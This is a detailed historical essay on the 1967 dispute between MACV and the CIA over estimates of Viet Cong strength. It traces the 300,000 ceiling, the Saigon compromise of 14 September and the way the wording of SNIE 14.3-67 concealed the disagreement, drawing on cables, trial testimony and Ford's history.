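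Komer, who had by now joined Westmoreland's staff, cabled Carver in June that an upward revision would make it look as though the United States had done a poor job of whittling down the enemy. Carver cabled Komer that month that the main problem was "the longstanding cultural lag in MACV's holdings". When Carver visited Saigon in July, Komer warned him that higher figures would cause trouble for MACV while Westmoreland was asking for more troops. Westmoreland was also telling the President that the troops he already had were wearing the enemy down, so a higher count was awkward for him, even though a larger enemy would normally help a general who wanted reinforcements.

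On 23 June, the Board of National Estimates in Washington took up the first draft of SNIE 14.3-67, which put the enemy at about 500,000. General Richard Collins, who chaired the meeting, called the figures "the guts of the estimate". George Fowler of the DIA said he spoke for all the military services and that they wanted to keep the official order of battle. Fowler had taken Adams's draft paper to Saigon the previous September and had been receptive to its argument. According to the CIA's minutes, the Army's representative said he would rather not get involved, then suggested using MACV's count "studded with caveats".

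Carroll was also uncomfortable. He privately told the CIA that he wanted a higher total, and he told Westmoreland that the estimate would have to wait until August while the DIA reconsidered. But he also assured Westmoreland that he did not want a "knock-down, drag-out fight". Helms wanted the agencies to agree on a figure.

### What a command position did to the staff

George Allen of the CIA recalled that Hawkins confided in him in July. "Our hands are tied; this is a command position," Hawkins said. He told Allen that MACV had to stay within a total of 300,000, although he personally shared Allen's estimate of 500,000.

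A command position is a figure or view that a commander has adopted and his officers must defend. Military staffs need this custom for plans. Officers argue over a plan until the commander decides, and then they all carry it out, because an army cannot follow conflicting plans. The custom works badly for an estimate, since a general's decision cannot change the number of enemy soldiers. An officer whose commander had settled on 300,000 could listen to the CIA's evidence, and even believe it, but he had no authority to accept it. Unless he confided in someone, as Hawkins did in Allen, the other side would mistake the commander's number for the military analysts' own conclusion.

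Hawkins told the jury in 1985 that Davidson and Colonel Charles Morris, who directed the production of intelligence, had ordered him to produce an estimate of no more than 300,000. He said he first "skimmed" off a few thousand troops, and they rejected the result. After several more conversations, he told them to name the figure they wanted and he would support it. "I abdicated my position as order of battle chief," he said. He then ordered his subordinates to lower their estimates. He knew of no evidence that justified those orders, and he admitted he had known at the time that they were improper.

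Three of the officers below him described similar orders, and Farber (1985), in *In Testimony for CBS, Ex-Officers Say Enemy Count Was Distorted*, reported their accounts:

- Lieutenant Colonel David Morgan said that Hawkins ordered him to have the analysts lower their figures for administrative units.
- Lieutenant Marshall Lynn, who worked on supply units, said that a colonel whose name he had forgotten ordered him to cut their size by 25 percent. Lynn called this "complete madness". Moïse's summary of his affidavit dates the order to late August or early September.
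- Lieutenant Richard McArthur said that in the fall someone halved his figures for guerrillas. When he protested to Colonel Paul Weiler, Weiler told him to "lie a little". Weiler had died by the time of the trial and could not answer.

Adams told the jury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Westmoreland Trial Focuses on Struggle Between Two Men*, that by August Hawkins's estimates had fallen from 100,000 guerrillas to 65,000, from 140,000 political cadres to between 80,000 and 85,000, and from 75,000 service troops to between 17,000 and 35,000. Together these cuts removed 130,000 to 153,000 people. The August figures match or bracket the ones MACV took into the September talks, but the starting figures depend on Adams's word about Hawkins's views. The official count of cadres rose in these months, from 39,000 to 85,000. If Adams was right, MACV was raising its published count of cadres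 while cutting its analyst's larger estimate.

Davidson denied that there was a ceiling and said the estimate was the best MACV could produce. Westmoreland also denied setting an arbitrary maximum, and his lawyers planned to argue that if Hawkins had made arbitrary cuts, he had done so without his commander's authority. The junior officers could not say who was right, because they knew only what their immediate superiors had told them. Their testimony is good evidence that the staff worked to a limit, but weaker evidence that Westmoreland set it.

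According to Allen, Graham told him years later that "of course" he had not believed the 300,000 figure, but had defended it because it was the command position. Allen is the only source for this conversation and for the one with Hawkins in July 1967, but Hawkins confirmed under oath the substance of his admission.

### The August meetings

In August the military agencies met at the Pentagon to settle their own differences. Brigadier General George Godding led MACV's delegation. Lieutenant Colonel George Hamscher, who represented the Pacific Command, had orders to support MACV fully. That left only the DIA to argue. Major John Williams, from its Vietnam desk, recalled that he and his colleagues were "a little queasy" about MACV's numbers and asked for some flexibility. Whenever they had the delegation telephone Saigon, MACV refused to change the numbers.

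The officers then worked down the list of enemy forces, reducing entries until the total fit. Williams called this "ballpoint analysis" because they crossed out one number and wrote in another. Hamscher remembered telling Graham that it was wrong. He said Graham replied that if Hamscher had a better way of doing it, "let's have it". Hamscher had no better way to lower the total, so he kept quiet.

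Graham testified that he was in Saigon at the time, and Godding said he had not seen Graham at the conference. Hamscher may have mistaken the man or the occasion. In April 1968, after Tet, he and Graham wrote jointly to Helms to dispute the CIA's higher count, so Hamscher's objections were at least less settled than he later made them sound. In his interview he also said that the cuts at the Pentagon followed a formula for gains and losses and were not themselves dishonest, though he called the idea of a ceiling dishonest. The evidence for the ceiling is stronger. Mescall cites sworn statements from five officers, Godding, Hamscher, Hawkins, Williams and Kelly Robinson, that MACV enforced a limit of 300,000. Godding's statement carries the most weight because he appeared at the trial as a witness for Westmoreland.

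The military agencies then met the civilians as a bloc at CIA headquarters in Langley, Virginia. MACV's delegation offered 298,000, and the CIA argued for almost twice as many. Hawkins, who had brought MACV's figures, told the jury in 1985 that they "represented crap". On 18 August the Office of National Estimates produced a revised draft that included an estimate of 120,000 for the self-defense and secret self-defense forces.

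### The cables of 19 and 20 August

The new draft prompted a burst of cables from Saigon. They are the best evidence of what worried the command, because their senders were trying to win the argument and did not expect to explain it later to a jury.

Komer wrote to Carver on 19 August that he saw no case for counting "low-grade part-time hamlet self-defense forces". He warned that including them would cause a "ruckus" and widen the credibility gap, then the term for the public's distrust of official claims about the war. Davidson cabled Godding the same day, and Godding reported back to him over the next week.

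General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, put it most plainly in a cable to Wheeler, Sharp and Westmoreland on 20 August. He explained that the total with the militia would be 420,000 to 431,000, while MACV had been giving the press a figure of about 299,000. "We have been projecting an image of success," he wrote. He expected reporters to draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion as to the meaning of the increase" if the higher figure came out, and he asked that the estimate omit the militia figures entirely.

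In this passage Abrams did not claim that the range of 420,000 to 431,000 was wrong. Leaving out the draft's 120,000 militia was useful because it lowered his range to between 300,000 and 311,000, and the bottom of that range was only 1,000 above the number the newspapers already had.

Westmoreland sent his own cable to Wheeler and Sharp that day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-CIA Aide Testifies Westmoreland Doctored Figures* (1985), Adams testified that a cable from Westmoreland reached the Langley conference with the "command position" for dropping the self-defense forces. Until then, Adams said, no one had "put in concrete out of highest authority" what MACV's delegates were defending.

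### The command's defense

Abrams had a reasonable point about the newspapers. A reader who saw 299,000 one month and 420,000 to 431,000 the next would naturally conclude that the enemy had grown by 40 percent or more, when only the method of counting had changed.

The idea of counting the militia separately was also older than the quarrel over the ceiling. In early April four DIA analysts in Saigon recommended that MACV count only the guerrillas in its total for military forces. MACV rejected the proposal then but took up much the same position in the summer. Abrams repeated MACV's military case against counting part-time villagers and pointed out that many of them were women and old people. An officer could believe all this without thinking about the press. But these arguments had been just as good in April, and by August MACV had a large new number for the militia and a political reason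 not to print it.

The government could also have explained the change. In July 1964 Ambassador Maxwell Taylor raised the count of Viet Cong regulars from 28,000 to 34,000, a 21 percent increase. He told Washington that this was "not a sudden or dramatic increase" but the acceptance of units whose existence analysts had suspected for two or three years. Taylor was writing to officials, though, and reporters might have been less patient with a much larger correction in the middle of an unpopular war.

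On 18 August, the day before Komer's cable, Robert Ginsburgh, an Air Force officer on the White House staff, advised Walt Rostow, the President's national security adviser, to publicly release revised figures for past years along with the new total, so that readers could compare them on the same basis. His table, which the DIA had apparently compiled, showed the two kinds of militia falling from 150,000 in December 1964 to 120,000 in July 1967. Readers would have seen a larger enemy than before, but one whose militia was shrinking.

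Such a table would have answered Abrams's worry about a false impression of growth, but it would also have revealed that the government had been undercounting the enemy for years. Rostow warned Johnson that the press would "latch on to previous underestimate". On 26 August, a week after Ginsburgh's memorandum, Sharp endorsed Westmoreland's position and told Wheeler that the text must not mention the self-defense forces at all. He reasoned that readers would otherwise work out the total with the militia included.

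## The Saigon conference and the terms of the bargain

By late August 1967 the draft estimate included a number for the Viet Cong militia, and MACV was determined to have it removed. Helms sent Carver to Saigon to settle the count with the command. On 10 September Carver complained to Helms that MACV's officers were under orders and could not seriously discuss the evidence. On 14 September Carver agreed to an estimate with no number for the militia.

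Carver reported to Helms by cable throughout the conference, and Ford quotes the cables from CIA files. They give only Carver's side of some bad-tempered meetings, but he wrote them to his own chief within a day or so of the events, years before the argument became public.

### Carver's instructions

In January 1967 Helms predicted that the agencies would play "the Vietnam numbers game" more and more heatedly as the year went on. On 1 May he wrote on one of Carver's memoranda that the staff should simplify its suggestions and "move to get agreement from the military". At the June meeting on the draft he called the dispute over the count "the most important disagreement about the war" and told the agencies, "we've got to come to an agreement."

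None of these instructions named a figure. In 1992 Helms recalled that Carver had already known his view that the agencies had to produce agreed figures and that "it didn't mean a damn what particular figures were agreed to". He was recalling events from twenty-five years earlier, but his account matches what he had told the agencies at the time. Under such instructions, Carver could succeed by bringing back an agreement on any number, but not by bringing back a well-documented disagreement.

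His delegation included Adams and William Hyland, who headed the Far East staff of the Office of National Estimates, as well as the chief of the CIA's North Vietnam branch. It also included George Fowler of the DIA, which had already sided with MACV over the draft.

### From 10 to 12 September

Carver cabled Helms on 10 September that the mission was "frustratingly unproductive since MACV stone-walling, obviously under orders". MACV's officers would accept no total above 298,000. Carver called it an "inescapable conclusion" that Westmoreland, with Komer's encouragement, had in effect ordered them to stay below 300,000, apparently because a higher figure would bring too much criticism from the press. He hoped to see Westmoreland and Komer the next day and "loosen this straitjacket", and wrote that if he failed, "we are wasting our time."

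Carver inferred the order from the way the officers behaved, without having seen it in writing. He may also have relied on what Hawkins had told George Allen, who worked for Carver, in July. The cable shows that he did not believe MACV's figure was its analysts' honest opinion. He told Helms that the order made any serious discussion of the evidence impossible.

On 11 September Carver met Komer and Davidson. He reported that Davidson interrupted him repeatedly, accused him of impugning his integrity, and called MACV's figures a "final offer, not subject to discussion". The meeting ended in an impasse.

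Komer talked for an hour. He complained that MACV could not convince the press and the public of its progress, and he stressed the importance of "saying nothing that would detract from the image of progress". He called the draft estimate sloppy and thin. He said the CIA had only a few analysts on Vietnam and none of them knew much about it, though Allen had been studying the wars in Indochina since the early 1950s. Komer had once worked in the CIA's estimates office, so he knew how such papers came about. He insisted that the estimate give no number for the irregulars, because a number "would produce a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

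Komer's arithmetic was right, since MACV's 298,000 plus the draft's 120,000 militia comes to 418,000. But he reasoned backwards about the enemy, starting from the total he could accept and then working out which groups the estimate could count.

At a White House meeting in March 1967, before he moved to Saigon, Komer had been scornful of MACV's intelligence staff, particularly because he thought it was underestimating the enemy. In early April his friend Carver told him that the irregulars might number more than 300,000 and the whole enemy force as many as 500,000. Five months later Komer was defending MACV's lower number against Carver.

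Komer was blunter in private. Allen recalled a dinner during the conference at which Komer told Carver, "You guys simply have to back off." Komer said the true figure was "beside the point", because "some dove in State" would leak it to the press within hours. Allen told Ford this in 1990, so the wording may not be exact, but Carver had reported the same argument to Helms in 1967.

MACV's officers also repeated the command's military arguments against counting the militia. Ford writes that Carver's delegation "poked gaping holes" in the evidence behind MACV's figures but did not sway Graham or his estimates team at all.

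### The terms

Carver then took a proposal to Westmoreland. On 13 September he cabled Helms that the two of them had worked out a compromise, subject to Helms's agreement. In the cable, which Adams quoted from in his 1984 interview, Carver said they had decided to drop the self-defense militia from the order of battle and not to give a number for them. He called this a "major concession" to MACV.

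MACV, the CIA, the DIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed to the terms on 14 September. As Ford gives them, they were:

- a total of 249,000 for the enemy's military forces;
- a figure of 85,000 for the political cadres, apart from the military total;
- no number for the self-defense forces, secret self-defense forces, Assault Youths and similar groups.

Ford gives the military total without a breakdown, so the table compares it with the combined figures for regular forces, administrative services and guerrillas in MACV's September offer and the August Washington draft.

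| Category | MACV's offer | Washington draft | Agreement of 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forces, administrative services and guerrillas | 213,000 | 221,000–281,000 | 249,000 |
| Political cadres | 85,000 | 90,000 | 85,000 |
| Self-defense forces and similar groups | no number | 120,000 | no number |
| Sum of the numbers given | 298,000 | 431,000–491,000 | 334,000 |

The CIA did win a concession on the forces that both sides were willing to count. MACV raised its figure by 36,000, or 17 percent, which put it well inside the range in the Washington draft. The two sides had been only 5,000 apart on the cadres, and the agreement used MACV's number.

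MACV got its way on the militia. It also kept its largest printed total far below the 300,000 ceiling, even though the agreed numbers add up to 334,000. The table now listed the cadres separately from the military forces, so the sum did not have to appear. This suggests that the command could tolerate higher numbers as long as nobody added them up in print. MACV had been giving reporters a total of about 299,000, which included cadres and militia. Anyone who compared the new military total with that figure would see an enemy smaller by 50,000, though the drop came from a change in which groups were counted.

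Adding the draft's 120,000 militia to the agreed figures gives 454,000, near the middle of the August range. So Carver had accepted an estimate that left out about a quarter of the people his own side had been counting, without accepting that the enemy was as small as MACV claimed.

According to Charlie Company's *Order of Battle*, a short secondary account, the CIA dropped its demand to include the irregulars in the total and in return would add a passage explaining its position. MACV also compromised here, since Sharp had wanted the text not to mention the self-defense forces at all.

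But a sentence could not replace the missing number. A reader told that the enemy has 249,000 troops and also some militia cannot tell whether the militia number 20,000 or 200,000. He cannot add them to the total, compare their number with last year's or subtract their casualties. A busy official would probably remember the 249,000 and forget the militia. An official who did remember them would have to ask someone for the number that the estimate was supposed to provide.

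The four parties agreed to withhold the figure of 120,000 even though their own analysts hardly disputed it. MACV's specialists had also arrived at that number, and Adams said that everybody more or less accepted it.

### Whether Helms ordered it

Carver reported an impasse on the 12th and a deal by the 13th. Some participants attributed the change to an order from Helms.

Komer told Ford in 1990 that Carver had compromised "because that's what Helms told him to do". Adams wrote that a cable from Helms arrived on the third day of the conference and, "for all its euphemisms", left the delegation no choice but to accept the military's numbers. Thomas Powers, Helms's biographer, dated the cable to 11 September and gave the code names on it, KNIGHT for Helms and FUNARO for Carver.

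Carver denied it. He said he had seen Westmoreland, suggested the deal and then told Helms what they were going to do, and that Helms "did not give me any orders." Helms said in 1992 that he did not recall sending such a cable. R. Jack Smith, the CIA's head of analysis, remembered that Carver had suggested the compromise and that Helms had told him to use his own best judgment. Bobby Layton, who had written the first draft of the estimate, was then at the CIA's Saigon station. He had heard long ago that there was such a cable, but he had never seen it.

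Ford, who worked through the CIA's files, quotes no order from Helms. Moïse's list of documents from the libel suit includes cables from Carver to Helms dated 11 to 14 September but none from Helms to Carver. The list covers only part of the collection, so this absence is weak evidence that Helms gave no order. The evidence that he did comes from recollections and Powers's account.

The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Powers described an order to reach agreement, not to accept a particular number, and Adams admitted that the wording was indirect. If Helms cabled that he still needed an agreement and left the terms to Carver, Adams could fairly say that they had no choice and Carver that nobody had ordered him to make this deal. This is a guess, but it fits Carver's cable of the 13th, which asked for Helms's concurrence. Carver would hardly have needed to ask if Helms had already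 told him to take MACV's figures.

Helms was responsible for the bargain whether he sent that cable or not. Carver told him that the CIA was making a major concession and asked whether he agreed. On 15 September Helms wrote to Nicholas Katzenbach, the Under Secretary of State, that the parties had reached agreement.

### Why the CIA gave way

Carver's mandate put him in a weak position even without a new order. If the talks failed, MACV could go on printing its own order of battle, as it had for years, but Carver would go home without the agreement Helms had sent him to get. MACV's officers could therefore keep repeating "take or leave it" until he accepted their offer.

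The CIA's one strong threat was that Helms could publish the higher figure and let the DIA object in a footnote. Komer's fear of a leak shows how badly the command wanted to avoid that. But only Helms could make the threat, and he had been telling everyone since June that the agencies had to agree.

Carver also lacked a united delegation, while MACV presented a single position on its commander's authority. Layton remembered Hyland telling Adams that the particular numbers did not make much difference, while Adams raged against "rug bazaar bargaining". In Adams's memoir, Hyland told him that the political climate would not let MACV accept higher figures, and that Adams was living in a dream world. Fowler took positions halfway between Carver's and MACV's. Officers at the CIA's Saigon station had tended to defend MACV's limit because they too worried about the embarrassment of a much larger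 count.

Ford puts the most weight on the rank of Carver's opponents, and thinks Carver was outgunned whatever the evidence showed. They included Westmoreland, Ellsworth Bunker, the American ambassador, and Komer, who was close to President Johnson. In October, after the talks had ended to their satisfaction, Bunker warned the White House that a leak of the higher statistics would be "devastating". In Washington, Rostow had said in September that he was "outraged" at the intelligence agencies' "intellectual prudishness" over the lack of progress in pacification.

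This is probably right about why MACV did not move, but it may make Carver look weaker than he was. Ford writes that Carver had extraordinary access at Cabinet level and did not confine himself to intelligence. Until shortly after the Tet Offensive, he was also usually more optimistic about the war than most of his CIA colleagues. He could have got a hearing in Washington if he had wanted to keep disputing the estimate, but he may not have wanted to very much, and he later defended the compromise on its merits.

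Helms had his own reasons to want the argument over. The CIA supported McNamara's view that the bombing of North Vietnam was not seriously hampering the enemy, which the military services and the White House strongly opposed. In the same month that Abrams and Komer sent their cables about the militia, General Wheeler made clear in testimony on the air war that he disagreed with some of the intelligence community's conclusions. Powers thought the struggle over bombing made the order-of-battle fight "look like a mild disagreement", and that Helms did not want both at once.

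Ford finds this plausible and adds that Helms may have feared that tying the CIA to figures other officials considered extreme would damage its credibility and his own access to policymakers. Helms's 1992 phrase about "broader considerations" fits either motive, though he did not say what the considerations were. Ford quotes no document from 1967 in which Helms connects the two disputes. If Helms did trade one for the other, he gave up a count that his analysts thought was right in order to protect their work on bombing. A Director with limited influence might reasonably make that choice, but readers of the estimate would not know he had made it.

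In War on the Rocks' *Cooking the Books on the Islamic State and the Viet Cong* (2015), Mark Stout wrote that Carver's reasoning "remains unclear to this day". The result is easier to explain. Helms had asked for an agreement, whatever the number, and had sent Carver to negotiate with people who cared about little besides the number. Pressure from senior officials and quarrels within the delegation made it harder for Carver to hold out. Nothing in Ford's account suggests that MACV produced new evidence between the 12th and the 13th that might have changed Carver's mind.

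### What the CIA could have done instead

The CIA could hardly have added a footnote, the most obvious alternative, because it would have been objecting to its own Director's paper. According to Adams, Abbot Smith, who succeeded Sherman Kent as head of the Office of National Estimates, later told him that the Board had had no choice, because Helms had agreed to accept the military's figure and "it was his paper ultimately".

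Helms chose the lower count, though he could have put the higher figure in the text and let the DIA dissent in a footnote. The CIA could not dissent in a footnote itself. The State Department's intelligence bureau could have done so, but it joined the agreement on the 14th.

Helms could also have printed the two counts side by side, as Allen Dulles had done with two opinions in 1956. A table of a few lines, with a column for each count, would have shown readers that the militia made up most of the gap. But the President would then have learned, in the middle of a war, that his intelligence services disagreed about the size of the enemy, which Helms wanted to avoid. In May 1968, after Tet, Helms sent the White House a report that gave both counts, 280,000 to 330,000 from the military agencies and 450,000 to 600,000 from the CIA.

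A single range covering both positions would have been less useful. It would have run from 298,000 to 491,000, and readers would have assumed that the truth lay near the middle, even though the militia either belonged in the total or did not, and nobody thought that 60,000 of them should be counted. A better version would have given a range of 213,000 to 281,000 for the forces that everyone counted and a separate line for the militia. Even the top of that range was below MACV's ceiling. The command would still have objected to the militia line, because reporters could have added the militia to the other forces and published the total.

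Helms told President Johnson the day after the estimate went out that he had considered not issuing one. Without an estimate, the agencies would have kept their separate figures, and McNamara had already arranged to get the CIA's assessments directly. No one could have cited the Director's signature as proof of agreement. But according to Adams, enemy manpower was only one of the paper's subjects, so Helms would have discarded the rest too. He would also have had to explain to the officials waiting for it why there was no estimate.

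Any of these choices would have made the dispute visible, either in the estimate or through the lack of one. That would have been embarrassing, and Komer was probably right that someone would have leaked the dispute. The bargain of 14 September postponed the embarrassment.

### Thanks and anger

The tone of the official messages changed at once. On 12 September Carver had described Davidson's outbursts. On the 18th he asked Helms to thank Davidson and "all of his able, most impressive staff" for their briefings and help. Helms reported to Katzenbach that Bunker was "most pleased", and that he and Westmoreland had been "very complimentary" about the visitors from Washington.

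This was mostly politeness. By early November Carver was complaining of "MACV J-2 childishness", because CIA officers in Saigon now needed the command's written permission to visit its working analysts. The Saigon station had earlier sympathized with the ceiling, but after the conference it observed that MACV still officially listed the "ridiculous" figure of 112,760 irregulars.

When Allen heard about the deal, he thought about resigning from the CIA. "I had never been so angry in my life," he recalled. According to Charlie Company, he blamed Helms for the surrender. At the libel trial he testified that the agency had "sacrificed its integrity on the altar of public relations and political expediency". Allen was Carver's deputy for Vietnam and had studied the enemy longer than almost anyone else in the government, so his reaction is good evidence that the agreement did not reflect the judgment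 of the CIA's specialists.

Adams had protested in Saigon and continued to protest in Washington. He told Carver that Westmoreland's figures were "a monument of deceit" and that the CIA had acquiesced in "half-truths, distortions, and sometimes outright falsehoods". When a member of the Board of National Estimates asked him whether the agency had gone "beyond the bounds of reasonable dishonesty", Adams replied that it had done so even before the Saigon conference.

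Adams said in 1984 that he had not made the concession himself. As far as he knew, he attended every meeting on the estimate from June until it was nearly ready for signature in November. He said that he began by defending "a CIA view and my view", but that after September the view he defended was increasingly just his own.

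## How the published estimate concealed the disagreement

The bargain of 14 September settled which groups the estimate could count. The Office of National Estimates then took two more months to word it in a way that all the agencies would accept. The version Helms issued on 13 November put the enemy's "Military Force" at 223,000 to 248,000 or more.

One archive catalogues the declassified text of SNIE 14.3-67 under a misleading title, the CIA's *Bomb Damage Inflicted on North Vietnam through Fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), though the paper is mostly about Communist manpower, organization and supplies. The estimate contains very little about enemy strength that was plainly untrue, but its paragraphs on the subject omit that CIA analysts had put the total near half a million and that MACV's own staff had estimated the militia at 120,000 two months earlier.

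### The sum in paragraph 37

In paragraph 23 the CIA's drafters listed seven groups that made up the Communist organization in South Vietnam. Over the next fourteen paragraphs they described each group and gave current numbers for four, but included only three in the total.

| Group | Number in the estimate | In the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular forces | about 118,000 | yes |
| Administrative services | at least 35,000–40,000 | yes |
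| Guerrillas | 70,000–90,000 | yes |
| Political cadres | a "hard core" of 75,000–85,000 | no |
| Self-defense forces | no current number; about 150,000 in early 1966 | no |
| Secret self-defense forces | no number | no |
| Assault Youths | no number | no |

The low figures for the first three groups add up to 223,000 (118,000 + 35,000 + 70,000), and the high figures add up to 248,000 (118,000 + 40,000 + 90,000). These totals are the two ends of the range in paragraph 37.

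The negotiators in Saigon had agreed on 249,000 for the same three groups. The published estimate instead gave a range with a midpoint of 235,500 and a top of roughly 249,000. It also turned the 85,000 cadres agreed in Saigon into the top of a range. The words "at least" before the military total partly offset these changes, but only for readers who noticed them.

A reader who wanted to know the size of the whole organization could try adding the other groups to the "Military Force". Adding the cadres and the early 1966 figure for the self-defense forces gives 448,000 to 483,000. This total is only illustrative, because the self-defense figure was well over a year older than the rest and the drafters believed that the force had shrunk since then. It also omits the secret self-defense forces and the Assault Youths. Replacing the 1966 figure with MACV's September figure of 120,000, which covers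 both the self-defense and secret self-defense forces, gives 418,000 to 453,000. Either way, the whole was 1.8 to 2 times the size of the "Military Force".

### The groups without a place in the total

The drafters removed the cadres from the military order of battle. Their reason, given in paragraph 31, was that the political organization's functions were "not primarily military". This was a defensible way to classify the enemy, but it was new. The previous year's estimate, *North Vietnamese Military Potential for Fighting in South Vietnam* (1966), had included 40,000 "armed political cadre" in its table of military strength. Paragraph 31 does not mention the change. It does describe the political organization as something the Americans would eventually have to overcome along with the soldiers and guerrillas.

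To justify giving no current figure for the militia, the drafters cited uncertainty rather than a definition. They wrote in paragraph 36 that the evidence did not allow them to estimate the militia's present size with any measure of confidence. Adams objected in his 9 November memorandum for the CIA that the other numbers were no firmer. The passage on guerrillas supports him, because the drafters gave a range for the guerrillas despite admitting "considerable uncertainty" about low-level Viet Cong reporting on them.

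The CIA's drafters explained in paragraph 24 that they used ranges because their information on everyone but the regulars was less reliable, less current and less detailed. They could have given a wide range for the militia too. In July 1966, *North Vietnamese Military Potential for Fighting in South Vietnam* had warned that its totals for guerrillas, cadres and support troops indicated only "a rough order of magnitude", but it still printed the totals and added them up.

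Officials had been waiting for better numbers. An earlier estimate, *SNIE 14.3 1 67* (1967), gave 121,000 for the regular forces in August and referred readers to the forthcoming paper for the figures still in dispute. That paper came out three months later with no current figure for the militia, the group that had caused most of the disagreement.

The drafters also argued against any grand total, writing in paragraph 37 that it would be misleading to add together groups with "widely different missions and degrees of skill or dedication". This is a fair warning to anyone who might read 480,000 as the number of soldiers about to attack. But the "Military Force" also mixed different groups, including North Vietnamese infantry, supply clerks and village guerrillas. And objecting to a total did not justify withholding the separate figure for the militia.

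The estimate was more candid in other places. It said that the militia groups were still large and inflicted casualties on allied troops, and that the whole organization was "of course considerably greater" than the figure for the Military Force. It also said that the enemy's reported military losses included some militia members, which warned careful readers not to subtract those losses from the total.

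The estimate plainly acknowledges that its total left out a great many people, but the acknowledgment is badly placed. It comes in paragraph 37, after long passages on North Vietnamese manpower, trucks and supply routes. The conclusions at the front, which a busy official would read first, gave firmer numbers.

### The numbers in the conclusions

The CIA's draft of 21 October, catalogued as *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for fighting in South Vietnam* (1967), had no strength figures in its conclusions, which stated only that Communist strength had declined in the past year, mostly at the lowest levels. By 13 November the CIA had added figures of 70,000–90,000 for the guerrillas and 118,000 for the regular forces, and a statement that the guerrillas had suffered a "substantial reduction" since early 1966.

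Those two figures add up to 188,000–208,000. This may explain a small mistake in Ford's history, which gives the estimate's count of the enemy as 208,000 at most. Paragraph 37 gives "at least" 223,000–248,000. The difference of 35,000–40,000 exactly matches the administrative services, for which that conclusion gave no figure. If Ford took his number from the front of the paper, he got too low a total despite having spent most of his career in the office that wrote it. Officials with less time and training could easily have made the same mistake.

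The conclusions also stressed that enemy strength had fallen in the past year, although the drafters could not say what it had been a year earlier. They admitted in paragraph 24 that the agencies had previously underestimated every group except the regulars, so the old numbers could not be used as a starting point for measuring a trend. In the introductory note they wrote that they had not tried to reconstruct past strength, because the basic data were "incomplete and unreliable".

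They had evidence that the number of guerrillas had fallen. The guerrillas had lost men in combat and to the regular units, the Viet Cong controlled fewer people, and recruiting had become harder. Adams also thought the number had probably fallen, though by less than the estimate implied. But none of this evidence showed how much it had fallen, and a reader who wanted a figure would naturally look at the previous estimate.

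That comparison would have misled him. In July 1966 the agencies had put enemy military strength at 260,000–280,000. The November 1967 range was 32,000 to 37,000 lower, but this apparent progress came entirely from removing the armed cadres. Without its 40,000 cadres, the 1966 total falls to 220,000–240,000, slightly below the November 1967 total.

Even the corrected comparison is unreliable. The 1966 estimate listed 100,000 to 120,000 "guerrillas", a range centered close to 112,760, the South Vietnamese figure for guerrillas and militia combined. The 1966 estimate had probably used that figure under the wrong name. If so, the 1967 total left out two groups that the 1966 total had included, and nobody could compare the totals without a number for the militia. The regular forces, the only group that both estimates counted well, had gone from 101,000 to 118,000. But according to the 1967 text,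 they had been slightly above 118,000 a year before it appeared, so they had either grown or shrunk depending on the starting date.

### The Air Force's footnotes

The October draft also shows that an agency could still object in writing while the drafters were finishing the paper. The Air Force's intelligence chief, through his representative, objected to at least four passages, dissenting from two and reserving his position on the others.

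| Passage in the October draft | Air Force note | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| The Communists' supply systems had been able to meet higher levels of combat | dissent | drafters reworded the sentence; no dissent |
| North Vietnam could call up some 100,000–200,000 more men, besides its yearly draft class | dissent from the paragraph | no numbered dissent |
| Infiltration slackened after July 1966, and the regular forces seemed to have reached their planned size | reservation | same sentence; no reservation |
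| There was little firm evidence of how many infiltrators air strikes had killed or wounded | reservation | drafters removed the sentence |

The changes to the first and last passages were useful to the Air Force. In the CIA's October draft, the first passage said that the supply systems had expanded and were coping. In the published text, the expansion gave the Communists "greater flexibility to cope with the effects of air interdiction", meaning the bombing of supply routes. The new wording credited the bombing with effects that the enemy needed to cope with, and the Air Force evidently found it easier to accept.

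The sentence on casualties was in the CIA's draft of 21 October but had been removed from the published paragraph on air attacks by 13 November. It was an admission of ignorance, and removing it made the paper slightly less informative. The Air Force's reservation about infiltration did not change the disputed sentence, which is word for word the same in the CIA's draft and final version.

The numbering of the published notes shows that the dissent on manpower did not appear as a numbered footnote. Note 3 deals with census figures in paragraph 3, and note 4 refers to a map at the start of the discussion of supply routes. The paragraph on manpower reserves came between them, so it had no numbered note. Note 5 is about Cambodia and note 6 about provincial commands, so no agency attached a numbered footnote to any of the figures for enemy strength in the South either.

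All four objections touched on whether bombing and other pressure were working, a subject on which the Air Force had a record to protect. The Air Force had standing to object and used it to get at least some of the wording changed before it withdrew. The CIA's analysts most wanted to dissent from the strength figures, but they had no such standing, and the agencies that did had accepted the September terms.

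The use of "we" in SNIE 14.3-67 added to the impression of agreement. The estimate uses "we estimate" throughout, including for the figure of 223,000–248,000, and readers would take "we" to mean the intelligence agencies as a whole. It included people who thought the total was about half a million and people who had orders to keep it under 300,000. By contrast, the CIA's *A Review of the Situation in Vietnam* (1967), dated 8 December, carries a note that the memorandum was the agency's work alone, so a policymaker who read the note knew whose opinion he was getting.

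### Adams's comments on the drafts

Adams's memorandum of 9 November is the best evidence of how the text changed between drafts. He wrote it "as a matter of permanent record" and marked the views as his own, not those of Carver's office, where he worked. The office allowed him to send it to the Board of National Estimates and the CIA's analytical directorate, so the officials responsible had his written objections four days before the estimate came out.

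He showed how the figure for the administrative services had shrunk from draft to draft:

1. The first draft gave 75,000–100,000.
2. A later draft gave 50,000–75,000.
3. The next gave 40,000–60,000.
4. Another gave "at least 35–40,000" and added that the number "could be considerably higher".
5. The drafters then deleted the phrase about a higher number and kept "at least".

Each new range shared at least one value with the one before it, so no single cut looked like a complete reversal. Yet the top of the last range was only a little over half the bottom of the first. Adams was a party to the dispute, but two other documents support parts of his list. The CIA's May paper had the first range, and the Washington draft of August had the third. Adams mentioned no new evidence that would explain the cuts, and he thought most people who knew the subject believed the true number could be much higher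 than 40,000.

The phrase "at least" bothered him more than the numbers did. It made the sentence "technically accurate", he wrote, while hiding the possible existence of tens of thousands of soldiers. Readers can normally see from a range how far off the estimate might be in either direction. Readers of "at least 35,000–40,000" learn only that the number might be higher, and have to guess whether by 1,000 or by 50,000.

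Adams also objected to the paragraph on the Assault Youths, in which the drafters wrote that little information was available on the group's strength or distribution. Adams, who had written the first memorandum on the group in February, replied that the CIA had documents from the corps' headquarters, extensive records from one Viet Cong region and a number of local rosters. He thought nobody had done the research. The drafters' sentence remained in the published paragraph.

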